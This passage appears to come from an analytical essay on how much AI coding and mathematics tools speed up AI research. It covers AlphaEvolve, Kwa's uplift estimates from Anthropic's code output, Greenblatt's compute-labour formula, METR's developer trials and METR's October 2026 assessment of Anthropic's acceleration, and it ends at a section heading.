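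Experiment tooling is easier to put off. A researcher who wants to compare forty versions of a model needs scripts that start the runs, record their settings, collect the scores and draw the graphs. If the scripts are clumsy, she will try ten versions instead. With a good coding assistant, she can build tools so quickly that she may make one for a question that will occupy her for only an afternoon.

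Data pipelines turn raw web pages into training material. They extract the text, remove duplicates, discard junk and cut what remains into fragments. Small mistakes can do a lot of damage. For example, a step that deletes extra spaces would also delete the indentation that Python depends on, and a model trained on the output would learn to write Python that doesn't run. The step is easy to code, but someone has to think to check what it does to programs.

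Writing GPU routines, such as the blocked matrix multiplication described earlier, is the most specialised of these jobs. Few programmers know the hardware well enough to do it, so a laboratory may wait months for a faster routine.

Much of the code at an AI company, however, has nothing to do with research. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors in Anthropic's API a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes helped customers but did not improve any model. Counts of all the code written at a company therefore overstate how much was written for research.

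### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic has a test that comes close to the last kind of job. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The faster version must pass the same correctness checks as the original.

Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3x in May 2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

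If a program runs 52 times faster, about 98% of its original running time must have been avoidable. That could hardly be true of code that a company's best engineers had already tuned for years. Anthropic similarly says in a footnote that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training.

The comparison between models is more informative than the comparison with people, because both models worked from the same kind of starting point towards the same goal. In eleven months Claude went from slightly below the human result to far above it. But Anthropic's article gives the human result for a working day or less, and does not report how far an expert would get in a week or how much time and computing power the models used.

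Anthropic calls the task a miniature version of the experimental research loop. This is fair, since the model forms a guess about what is slow, tests it and uses the result to choose its next attempt. But Anthropic chose the goal and the measure of success beforehand. Measuring speed would not help a researcher decide whether this small model was worth training at all. Weston and Foerster list research activities from identifying problems to analysing errors, and argue for the same reason that there is "much more to 'solving' AI than coding alone".

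### Where mathematics changes how a model trains

Mathematics is used throughout machine learning, but most of the calculations and proofs researchers need day to day are short. They estimate how much memory a model needs, work out the gradient of a new loss function, or check whether two averages differ by more than chance. The rounding argument above, for example, takes three lines to prove and changes what happens to every weight.

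A more important example is a modern way of computing attention, the part of a language model that lets each fragment of text draw on the others. For each fragment, the model gives each of the others a score s, then turns the scores into weights by dividing each e^s by the sum of them all. With n fragments there are about n² scores, and a straightforward program writes them all to the chip's slow main memory.

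The program can avoid writing the full table of scores to main memory by processing the scores in blocks. It keeps the largest score so far, m, and a running sum of e^(s − m) for each score s. Subtracting m stops the numbers from becoming too large to store. If a later block contains a larger score m′, the program multiplies the running sum by e^(m − m′) before adding the new terms. The final answer is the same, apart from tiny rounding differences. FlashAttention, a widely used routine, relies on this rearrangement.

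A good school pupil could prove that the rearrangement is correct. The hard part was noticing that such a simple identity would help with a chip's memory, and skill at proving difficult theorems does not obviously include that. Proof is more directly useful for formally verifying an improvement once someone has found it.

Long proofs about training, such as the convergence bound for gradient descent, have had less influence on practice. Theory can still suggest which settings to try, but someone has to test them by experiment.

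### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) offers a good comparison between coding and mathematics because the company applied it to both. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes a function that scores the result. Two Gemini language models read earlier programs with their scores and propose edits. The system runs and scores each edited program, then stores it in a database. It draws examples from this database for the next round, so the models can build on good programs.

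The system needs a scoring function, and a person still decides what is worth improving. Novikov and colleagues concentrate on mathematics, computer science and system optimisation because a machine can usually score the answers there, and they acknowledge that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside the system's scope.

AlphaEvolve's clearest contribution to training was to a matrix-multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini on TPUs, its own AI chips. A kernel is a small program written for a particular operation on a particular type of chip. This one divides large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and many details of the hardware. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the tile size. Novikov and colleagues collected real matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave AlphaEvolve half of them to work with, and kept the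 other half to check that the rule also worked on other shapes.

The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had designed, and it cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The two figures are consistent if the kernel accounted for roughly a twentieth of the training time. The search took days, where engineers had previously needed months. Google put the rule into use, and 1% of a very large computing bill is a lot of money, but the speedup is still far smaller than 52x. Experts have already improved production code, so even an excellent result may shorten the whole run only slightly.

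None of this required new mathematics. Novikov and colleagues stress that the search changed only how the kernel divides up the work and kept the mathematical operation the same, so they could be confident that the answers stayed correct.

In a separate result, AlphaEvolve sped up a version of FlashAttention, a GPU routine, by 32%, and the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs by 15%. This version came from a model that Google runs on GPUs for inference (using a finished model to produce answers), not training. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the FlashAttention gain as "up to" 32.5%. Human experts confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs, which a system with strong proof skills might one day do instead.

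AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or tables of numbers, with 48 separate multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve's method works for matrices of complex numbers, where nobody had beaten 49 for 56 years.

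There are good reasons to doubt that this discovery produced the faster training, though both results involve matrix multiplication. Novikov and colleagues do not link the two. Going from 49 multiplications to 48 saves about 2%, and methods of this type need extra additions. Language models generally use real numbers, on which complex multiplications would waste effort. AI chips also have circuits built for the ordinary method. The tiling rule helped Gemini more because it suited the chips Google already had.

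Novikov and colleagues (2025) also tried the system on more than 50 mathematical problems and beat the best known answer on about 20% of them. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere, one more than the previous record. This is mathematical progress, but it has no obvious use in training a model. A short rule the system found for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, some of which could presumably go to AI research.

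Later work has continued both lines of research without connecting them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports that the system now regularly helps design TPUs and that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. These are Google's accounts of its own product. They concern better code and hardware, and the review attributes none of the training gains to a mathematical discovery.

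On the mathematical side, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) concerns ω, which is roughly the smallest power for which some method can multiply two n-by-n tables in about n^ω steps for large n. The schoolbook method gives 3 and Strassen's gives about 2.81. AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrote a program that searches for a smaller upper bound on ω. Each run of the program took about five hours on one GPU. The team then checked the bound with exact fractions to rule out rounding errors. The methods behind the best bounds save time only on tables far larger than any computer could hold, so improving the bound wouldn't make a training run cheaper.

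These published results from 2025 and 2026 include no case where a mathematical result found by AI later improved a model's training. Such a case may exist in unpublished work, since companies keep many of their training methods secret, and a new theorem could still turn out to be useful. For now, premise 1 of the objection holds for both skills, but premise 2, which requires a large effect on research as a whole, is much more plausible for coding than for mathematics.

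A rule could therefore probably permit a system that only proves formal theorems, since this would give AI developers little help. This is harder to do for general-purpose models, because a model that gets better at mathematics may also get better at seeing why a weight isn't changing during training, or why a table of scores need not fill the memory. Researchers use these small pieces of reasoning more than any other mathematics.

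## How a gain in coding turns into a gain in research

Premise 2 of the objection is a claim about size, so testing it requires measurement, and three measures are easy to confuse. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI raises the amount of code a person produces per hour spent coding. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output, including reading, planning and interpretation. Overall speed-up is the factor by which AI raises the pace of AI progress, which depends on computing power as well as on researchers. Coding uplift is usually the largest of the three and overall speed-up the smallest, so confusing them can make a modest gain look enormous.

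### Half a week of coding

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spends 20 of them coding, and finishes one experiment a week. The even split is an assumption, since the interviews described earlier suggest that coding takes much of researchers' time but give no percentage. She then gets an assistant that lets her code four times as fast.

If each experiment needs as much code and as much other work as before, it now takes her 5 hours of coding and 20 hours of everything else. She can finish 40/25, or 1.6, experiments a week. Let β be the share of her time that went on coding before she had the assistant, and g the coding uplift. Her researcher uplift U is then

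U = 1/(β/g + 1 − β)

which here is 1/(0.5/4 + 0.5) = 1.6. An assistant that wrote all her code instantly would still leave 20 hours of other work per experiment, so no coding uplift can take her past 2x. Computer scientists call this ceiling Amdahl's law.

Fixed proportions are a pessimistic assumption, because she can change how she works, for instance by testing more versions of a model when code is cheap. Economists often describe this kind of flexibility with a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which research output Y depends on the quantity of code C and of other work O:

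Y = C^β × O^(1 − β)

When β is one half, her output Y is the square root of the product of code C and other work O. If the same assistant lets her produce four times the code while her other work stays the same, her output rises 2x instead of 1.6x.

In this case she has no reason to change how she divides her hours. If she spends a fraction t of her time coding, her output is (gt)^β × (1 − t)^(1 − β). The coding uplift g multiplies this output by g^β whatever t is, so the best value of t does not change. Her output also has no ceiling, although each further doubling takes another fourfold gain in coding.

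### The elasticity of substitution

The two formulas differ in how easily code can replace other work, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If coding becomes 1% faster relative to other work, a sensible researcher raises her ratio of code to other work by σ%. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero because people need one of each, whatever the prices. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity because either can replace the other. The fixed-proportions formula has σ = 0, and the Cobb-Douglas formula has σ = 1.

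A general formula covers every case in which σ stays constant. Economists call it CES, for constant elasticity of substitution, and Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, applies it to people who use language models at work:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ − 1))

Setting σ to 0 gives the fixed-proportions formula, and as σ approaches 1 the result approaches g^β. For a researcher who spent half her time coding, the formula gives these results:

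| Elasticity σ | Researcher uplift from 4x coding | From 100x coding | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 3.3x | 4x |
| 1 | 2x | 10x | None |
| 2 | 2.5x | 50.5x | None |

The rows differ little for a 4x coding uplift, but for 100x the elasticity determines whether AI has doubled her output or increased it far more. People who agree about today's coding assistants can therefore disagree widely about what a near-perfect one would do.

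The formula's result also depends on whether the time share comes from before or after people started using AI. Suppose AI makes people five times as fast at tasks that take 10% of their time. With fixed proportions, Cunningham calculates a gain of 8.7% if the 10% describes the week before AI. If it describes the week after, the gain is 40%, because those tasks must have filled over a third of the old week. Anyone using a survey of how researchers spend their time now would first need to convert its answers to pre-AI shares.

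### Eight times as much code

Outsiders do not know how much AI has raised coding productivity at any AI company, but Anthropic has published data on code output. It reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged, on average, eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as they had before coding agents arrived. The company warns that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

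In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa worked out what the figure implies about research. Kwa is a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. The note gives his own view, which some of his colleagues dispute, and he says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

The 8x figure is a gain in total code, M, which can differ from coding uplift, g. If an engineer codes four times as fast but halves the time she spends coding, her total code only doubles. Under Cobb-Douglas, she keeps her coding hours the same, so M and g are both 8. If she spends half her working time coding, her researcher uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83x.

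For other elasticities, Kwa has to work backwards. A researcher who divides her time as well as possible will spend a share β × g^(σ − 1)/U^(σ − 1) of it on coding once she has the assistant. Her total code rises by g times the ratio of this new share to the old one, so

M = g^σ/U^(σ − 1)

With M fixed at 8, this equation and the CES formula determine both g and U:

| Elasticity σ | Coding uplift needed for 8x code | Time then spent coding | Researcher uplift |
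|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The last column changes little because two effects cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. Producing eight times as much code would then take an enormous speedup, which would free many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding as it gets faster, so a much smaller speedup would produce the same amount of code, but each extra line is worth more to them.

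The cancellation is so close partly by luck. Near σ = 1, the effect of the elasticity on U is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure is close to that. If total code had risen fiftyfold, the same equations would give a researcher uplift of 3.7x with σ at 0.5 and 13.5x with σ at 2, so the method will become less informative if code output keeps growing.

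The share of time researchers spend coding matters far more. Kwa uses one half because it is roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, but he acknowledges substantial uncertainty about it. Under Cobb-Douglas, 8x code would yield 1.9x research if the share were 30%, and 4.3x if it were 70%. His headline claim, that researcher uplift is above 2x in every model, holds only if researchers had spent more than about a third of their time coding.

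Kwa also argues that the 8x figure rules out fixed proportions. If each experiment needed a set amount of code, researchers could use at most twice as much code, because they could finish at most twice as many experiments. An elasticity (σ) of 0.3 would allow 8x, but only if researchers now spent 3.5% of their time coding, which he finds implausibly low. He concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

That inference assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. One reader suggested that if substitution is that hard, the extra code shows that people are spending their time badly. Anthropic could partly settle this by publishing the share of work time its researchers now spend coding. A share near 50% would suggest an elasticity near 1.

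### What the extra code is worth

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that every line of code is equally useful and that AI helps equally with all of it. Kwa relaxes this assumption by dividing code into routine and important code. He assumes that the uplift on important code is the cube root of the uplift on routine code, so a 13.8x gain on throwaway plotting scripts, for example, goes with a 2.4x gain on the code for a large training run. He also treats the two kinds as poor substitutes for each other. If routine code took between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, researcher uplift falls to between 2.33x and 2.66x.

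The estimate could be lower still if AI makes code wordier. In an early-2025 METR trial, ten developers finished some tasks with AI and some without, and their AI-assisted changes added an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines. Kwa calls the central estimate of 1.83 "sketchy". If Anthropic's code is wordier by that factor, its engineers produced only 4.4 times as much code after adjusting for the extra lines, and the model with two kinds of code gives 1.84x to 2.08x.

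He doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI already wrote most of the code when that rise began, and by his account the newer models are not much wordier than the older ones. One proposed test is to have an AI delete every useless line from samples of human-written and AI-written code without changing what the programs do, then compare how much each sample shrinks.

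A more serious problem is code that works but hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of every dependency in a project, and a complete rerun of a project's statistics for a single check. Cunningham calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks", luxuries that people take on only because AI has suddenly made them quick. In one of his examples, he spends five minutes a day on literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. He seems to be doing two days' work in one, but without AI he would never have spent eight hours a day on literature reviews.

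METR (2026) gives an example of how much a change in the mix of tasks can distort a productivity figure. An engineer splits her day evenly between documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five hours each. AI cuts the five hours to one, and she still splits her day evenly. She could now do her old mix of work 1.67 times as fast, which is the fixed-proportions result, but her new mix would take 3 times as long without AI. If documents and code combine as in Cobb-Douglas, the value of her work has risen by a factor of 2.24. She could therefore be right to tell a survey that her current work would take three times as long without AI, but that figure would overstate the gain in the value of her work.

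*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) explains that for true Cadillac tasks, where someone did almost none of the task before AI and does a great deal of it now, the apparent saving can exceed the real value by any factor. The fact that they did so little of it before is evidence that it was worth little compared with the time it took.

If people choose their tasks sensibly, this work must have some value. Kwa notes that AI speeds up this sort of work by less than 25x for most people at METR, so a task that would take an hour by hand must be worth at least 4% of an hour of the core code they would otherwise write. But people may not choose sensibly, since coding with AI can be more fun than other work, and developers in METR's trial were wrong even about whether AI was speeding them up.

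Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, finds an uplift of 2x plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. He suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, engineers are producing closer to 2.5 times as much real code. Cobb-Douglas would then give a researcher uplift of about 1.6x. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had similarly guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would probably get an uplift of less than 2x, because so much of the extra code would be nearly worthless.

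Readers asked who writes the code and what it is for. One suspected that most of the extra code goes into products such as Anthropic's coding assistant. That work could be an excellent use of engineers' time and still add nothing to research, like the 800 API fixes described earlier. Another reader, who builds software with agents, wrote that their team now tests ideas faster but finds good ones about as often as before. Rush also thinks Kwa worries too little about which employees the average covers.

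There is also reason to expect a higher figure, because Kwa assumes that AI gives no help with reading, planning or analysis. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the Cobb-Douglas result would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. His own central estimate, about 2.5x, also covers only coding agents.

His note makes a good case that the elasticity matters little at today's level of code output. Its case that researcher uplift exceeds 2x is weaker. If researchers spent a third of their time coding and AI code is 1.83 times as wordy, both plausible assumptions, the uplift is about 1.6x even if everything the code does is useful.

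### From faster researchers to faster progress

A researcher who works twice as fast doesn't get twice as many chips. Kwa therefore converts researcher uplift with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who writes for Redwood Research. It treats the pace of AI research as

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour is the speed at which researchers work and compute is the computing power they have for experiments. "Labour" here means that everyone works faster. Hiring more people would help less, since they have to coordinate and some steps cannot run in parallel.

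If AI makes researchers 2.83 times as productive and compute stays the same, overall progress speeds up by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. Doubling the overall pace would require researchers to be 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times as productive. Researchers could therefore be more than twice as productive without Anthropic moving twice as fast, which is how Kwa reconciles his estimate with the company's statement that AI has not come close to doubling its pace of progress.

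The exponent is an informed guess. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats values between 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible. Kwa's 2.83x gain becomes a research speed-up of 1.37x if the exponent is 0.3 and 2.07x if it is 0.7. Research speed would therefore have already doubled at the higher value, while at the lower value doubling it would take a 10x gain.

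Kwa also leaves out Greenblatt's adjustment for larger training runs, which faster researchers do not directly affect. Greenblatt estimates that better algorithms account for only about two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. With this adjustment, a 1.77x speed-up in algorithmic progress gives an overall speed-up of 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3, or about 1.5x, and doubling the overall pace needs a researcher uplift of about 5.3x instead of 3.5x.

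Other estimates of the uplift needed for a doubling are higher still. Redwood Research reads a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project as implying about 8x. Anthropic has estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, which would be 40x if it means the 4x that its staff reported in a survey. Redwood Research finds this hard to believe, and under Greenblatt's formula a 40x uplift would make AI progress more than five times as fast. The companies and their critics may mean different things by "uplift", but on any reading they disagree widely about how much speeding up researchers would speed up AI progress.

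Data from the companies have not settled the question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The price of computing fell steeply relative to wages, so they could examine how far each company shifted from researchers to computing power.

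Their simplest model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes chips and people good substitutes. A researcher short of chips might, for instance, design smaller experiments more carefully. Their other model assumes that research depends on experiments near the size of the largest models, which become more expensive as models grow. That model gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that chips and people work only in fixed proportions.

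If we keep Greenblatt's weights and put these elasticities into a CES formula, Kwa's 2.83x becomes a speed-up of about 1.9x if the inputs are good substitutes, and no speed-up if they are needed in fixed proportions and there are no spare chips. Neither estimate is strong evidence, because both rest on 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio taken from one press report about OpenAI in 2024.

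### The same sum for mathematics

There is no good measurement of how much time researchers spend on mathematics, so suppose it is 5%, or two hours of the researcher's 40-hour week. With fixed proportions, an AI system that did all her mathematics instantly would give her an uplift of at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05x. Under Cobb-Douglas, eight times as much mathematics would give her an uplift of 8^0.05, or about 1.11x. Greenblatt's conversion turns that 1.11x into an overall speed-up of about 6%.

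Under Cobb-Douglas, she would need 2^20 (about a million) times as much mathematics to double her output through mathematics alone, but only four times as much coding to double it through coding alone.

This is consistent with the earlier rounding experiment, which would have failed without one afternoon of mathematics. A small input can be essential even when more of it adds little, so the experiment's need for that calculation doesn't show that doing it in a minute would have helped much.

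The sum counts better mathematics only as hours saved on the same work, so it would greatly undervalue a theorem that showed how to train models with a tenth of the computing power. Published results contain nothing like this so far, but anyone who writes a rule to permit theorem provers accepts the risk that such a theorem will appear.

### How large a factor premise 2 needs

Whether premise 2 holds depends on what counts as a large factor. If a speed-up of a third or a half is enough, the premise probably holds for coding already. Under Greenblatt's simple formula, Rush's estimate of 2.5x as much real code gives an overall speed-up of about 1.3x, and Kwa's 8x gives about 1.8x. Both are much more than any compiler offers, though each depends on an assumed time share and a guessed exponent.

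Doubling the speed of AI progress is harder through coding alone. If coding takes half of researchers' time and must be combined with their other work in fixed proportions, even perfect coding would speed up progress by only 2^0.55, or 1.46x. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the lowest Kwa thinks plausible, a doubling would require a coding uplift of more than 200x. Under Cobb-Douglas, it would require about 12 times as much useful code as before AI, or 28 times with Greenblatt's correction for larger training runs.

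People who fear recursive self-improvement may have a different threshold in mind, the point at which progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that reaching it would require each added point on Epoch AI's capability index to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude models gained 16 points between early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If researchers became four times as productive over that time, as Anthropic's survey suggests, each point raised productivity by about 9%, because 1.09^16 is roughly 4.

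Cunningham and colleagues think 4x is very likely an overestimate. Kwa's 2.83x, spread over the same 16 points, would be under 7% per point, and even less after allowing for chips. But the return per point has probably been rising, so they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. METR (2026) reports that two of them, in a separate note, call the effect of better AI models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the model.

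A burst of acceleration could also end, because if a model speeds up only some parts of AI training, the other parts eventually limit the overall speed. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a GPU routine that already runs at 50% efficiency, which can at most double in speed however good the programmer is.

Similarly, once coding takes the researcher almost no time, speeding it up further gains her very little, and further progress has to come from the other 20 hours of her week. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. Better AI makes automated tasks more efficient and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If the tasks are needed in fixed proportions, an AI system that took over 10 of her 20 non-coding hours would raise her maximum speedup from 2x to 4x. Much of her non-coding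 work is choosing experiments and interpreting results, so the gain would then depend more on research judgement than on coding.

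## How much AI has sped up AI development so far

Kwa's estimate starts from a count of code and relies on assumptions for everything else. Researchers can measure the speedup more directly by timing people working with and without AI, or by tracking how quickly a company's models improve. METR has tried both, first in trials with software developers and then in an eleven-week assessment inside Anthropic.

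### Two trials with software developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers. They completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

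Developers in one study took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. They had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%.

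The slowdown is now out of date because the tools have improved enormously since then. The gap between the speed developers believed they were working at and their measured speed still matters, because much of what AI companies have published about their own productivity is what their staff believe.

METR began a second trial in late 2025, but it failed because developers had become too reluctant to work without AI. They chose which tasks to enter, knowing that any of them might be randomly assigned to be done without AI. One told METR (2026) that they avoided entering tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

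For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks. Five would take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours each with AI, and the other five would take 5 hours each either way. All ten would take 125 hours by hand and 35 with AI, so AI makes her about 3.6 times as fast. If she keeps the five 20-hour tasks out of the trial, the rest take 25 hours with or without AI, and the trial shows no benefit.

Developers also ran several agents at once. If someone supervises three tasks over the same three hours, it is unclear whether each took three hours or one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest. The trial cannot show how much larger, so there is still no reliable randomised estimate of the speed-up from recent tools.

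### What Anthropic's staff report

There is no good trial, so the most common evidence is what people say about their own work. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people at length. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that engineers said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, mostly the tedious ones.

Estimates soon became much higher. The 4x figure mentioned earlier comes from a survey in which staff rated Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research reasoned that, if 4x were taken literally, Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose it and have technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely.

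By October 2026 the average gain staff reported had reached about 12x for Anthropic's most capable internal model. That was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR judged the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not produce an equal gain for the company.

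By Greenblatt's formula, if researchers really were 12 times as productive and had the same chips, research would move 12^0.55, or about 3.9, times as fast. Allowing for larger training runs brings this down to about 2.9 times. That is close to the largest speedup METR thinks plausible based on other evidence, so the polls are hard to believe as a measure of how much AI has raised researchers' productivity.

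METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey. In May 2026, it reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It objected to the survey's sample size, coarse answer options and framing, and cited its own research on how poorly people answer such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence.

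In that review, METR also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR concluded that something like this was happening.

Anthropic has since tried to measure tasks instead of relying on opinion. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and disclosed that its own models had made the ratings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated the company's data and projected that Claude would be leading its research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

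The index is new, and two readings are too few to extrapolate from reliably. A share of tasks also doesn't measure speed. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and add little speed if the other three quarters delayed the whole project. It could also double the pace without leading any of the work, by making every researcher faster.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff had access to the company from 12 August to 29 October. Their effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny.

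METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change was due to AI, and what might stop it. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of how efficiently its training methods used computing power. It also shared figures on headcount, training compute, code output and spending on AI agents. METR interviewed about 15 staff members. It relied on Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models because it did not test them itself.

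METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR's main conclusion is that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is highly uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. The estimate is the judgement of most, but not all, of the people who worked on the project, and it draws on evidence they could not publish.

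### What the benchmark index measures

The public part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Epoch AI's method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. The model's expected score on that benchmark is then

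1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once, which lets it compare models that never took the same tests.

The formula also shows why easy benchmarks make capability hard to estimate. Raising a model's score from 50% to 51% takes an increase in C of about 0.04/α, while raising it from 97% to 98% takes about 0.42/α, ten times as much. A few faulty questions can therefore shift the estimated capability of a model that answers nearly everything correctly. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning its models are approaching the top score.

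Capability also has no natural unit. Nobody can check whether a gain from 150 to 160 points is as large as one from 140 to 150, because the answer depends on assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a critical commentary by Brinsa (2026), other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed give estimates of the speedup from 1.1x, which is hardly any, to 2.9x, and most of them fit the data about equally well. The published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty in these assumptions, so it makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

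The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of at least 1.5x when it released Opus 5.5 in September, and Infobae reports that the technical documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7x. METR got 1.9x because it included newer models. Three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. With only the public models, the data could be read as a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived. Including the newer models makes a lasting change of pace more plausible.

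METR's estimate fell to 1.4x when it included models from every developer. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, making the later rise look too steep, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. If the first is right, Anthropic has accelerated less than the 1.9x estimate suggests.

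Even a perfect version of the index would cover only tasks that a program or another language model can grade. METR warns that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In earlier work, METR gave an AI agent tasks from the first developer trial. The agent's code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). That agent is now old, but a benchmark that runs only the tests would still count such code as a success.

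The index therefore cannot show a gain in research judgement. The researcher with the 16-bit weights could not have used an automatic grader to find out whether her idea was worth two days of computing time. METR found that Anthropic, with help from AI, is getting better at making models that do well-specified tasks. The scores would look the same whether or not those models had also become better at deciding what to study.

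The error could run in the other direction too. METR notes that growth on the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

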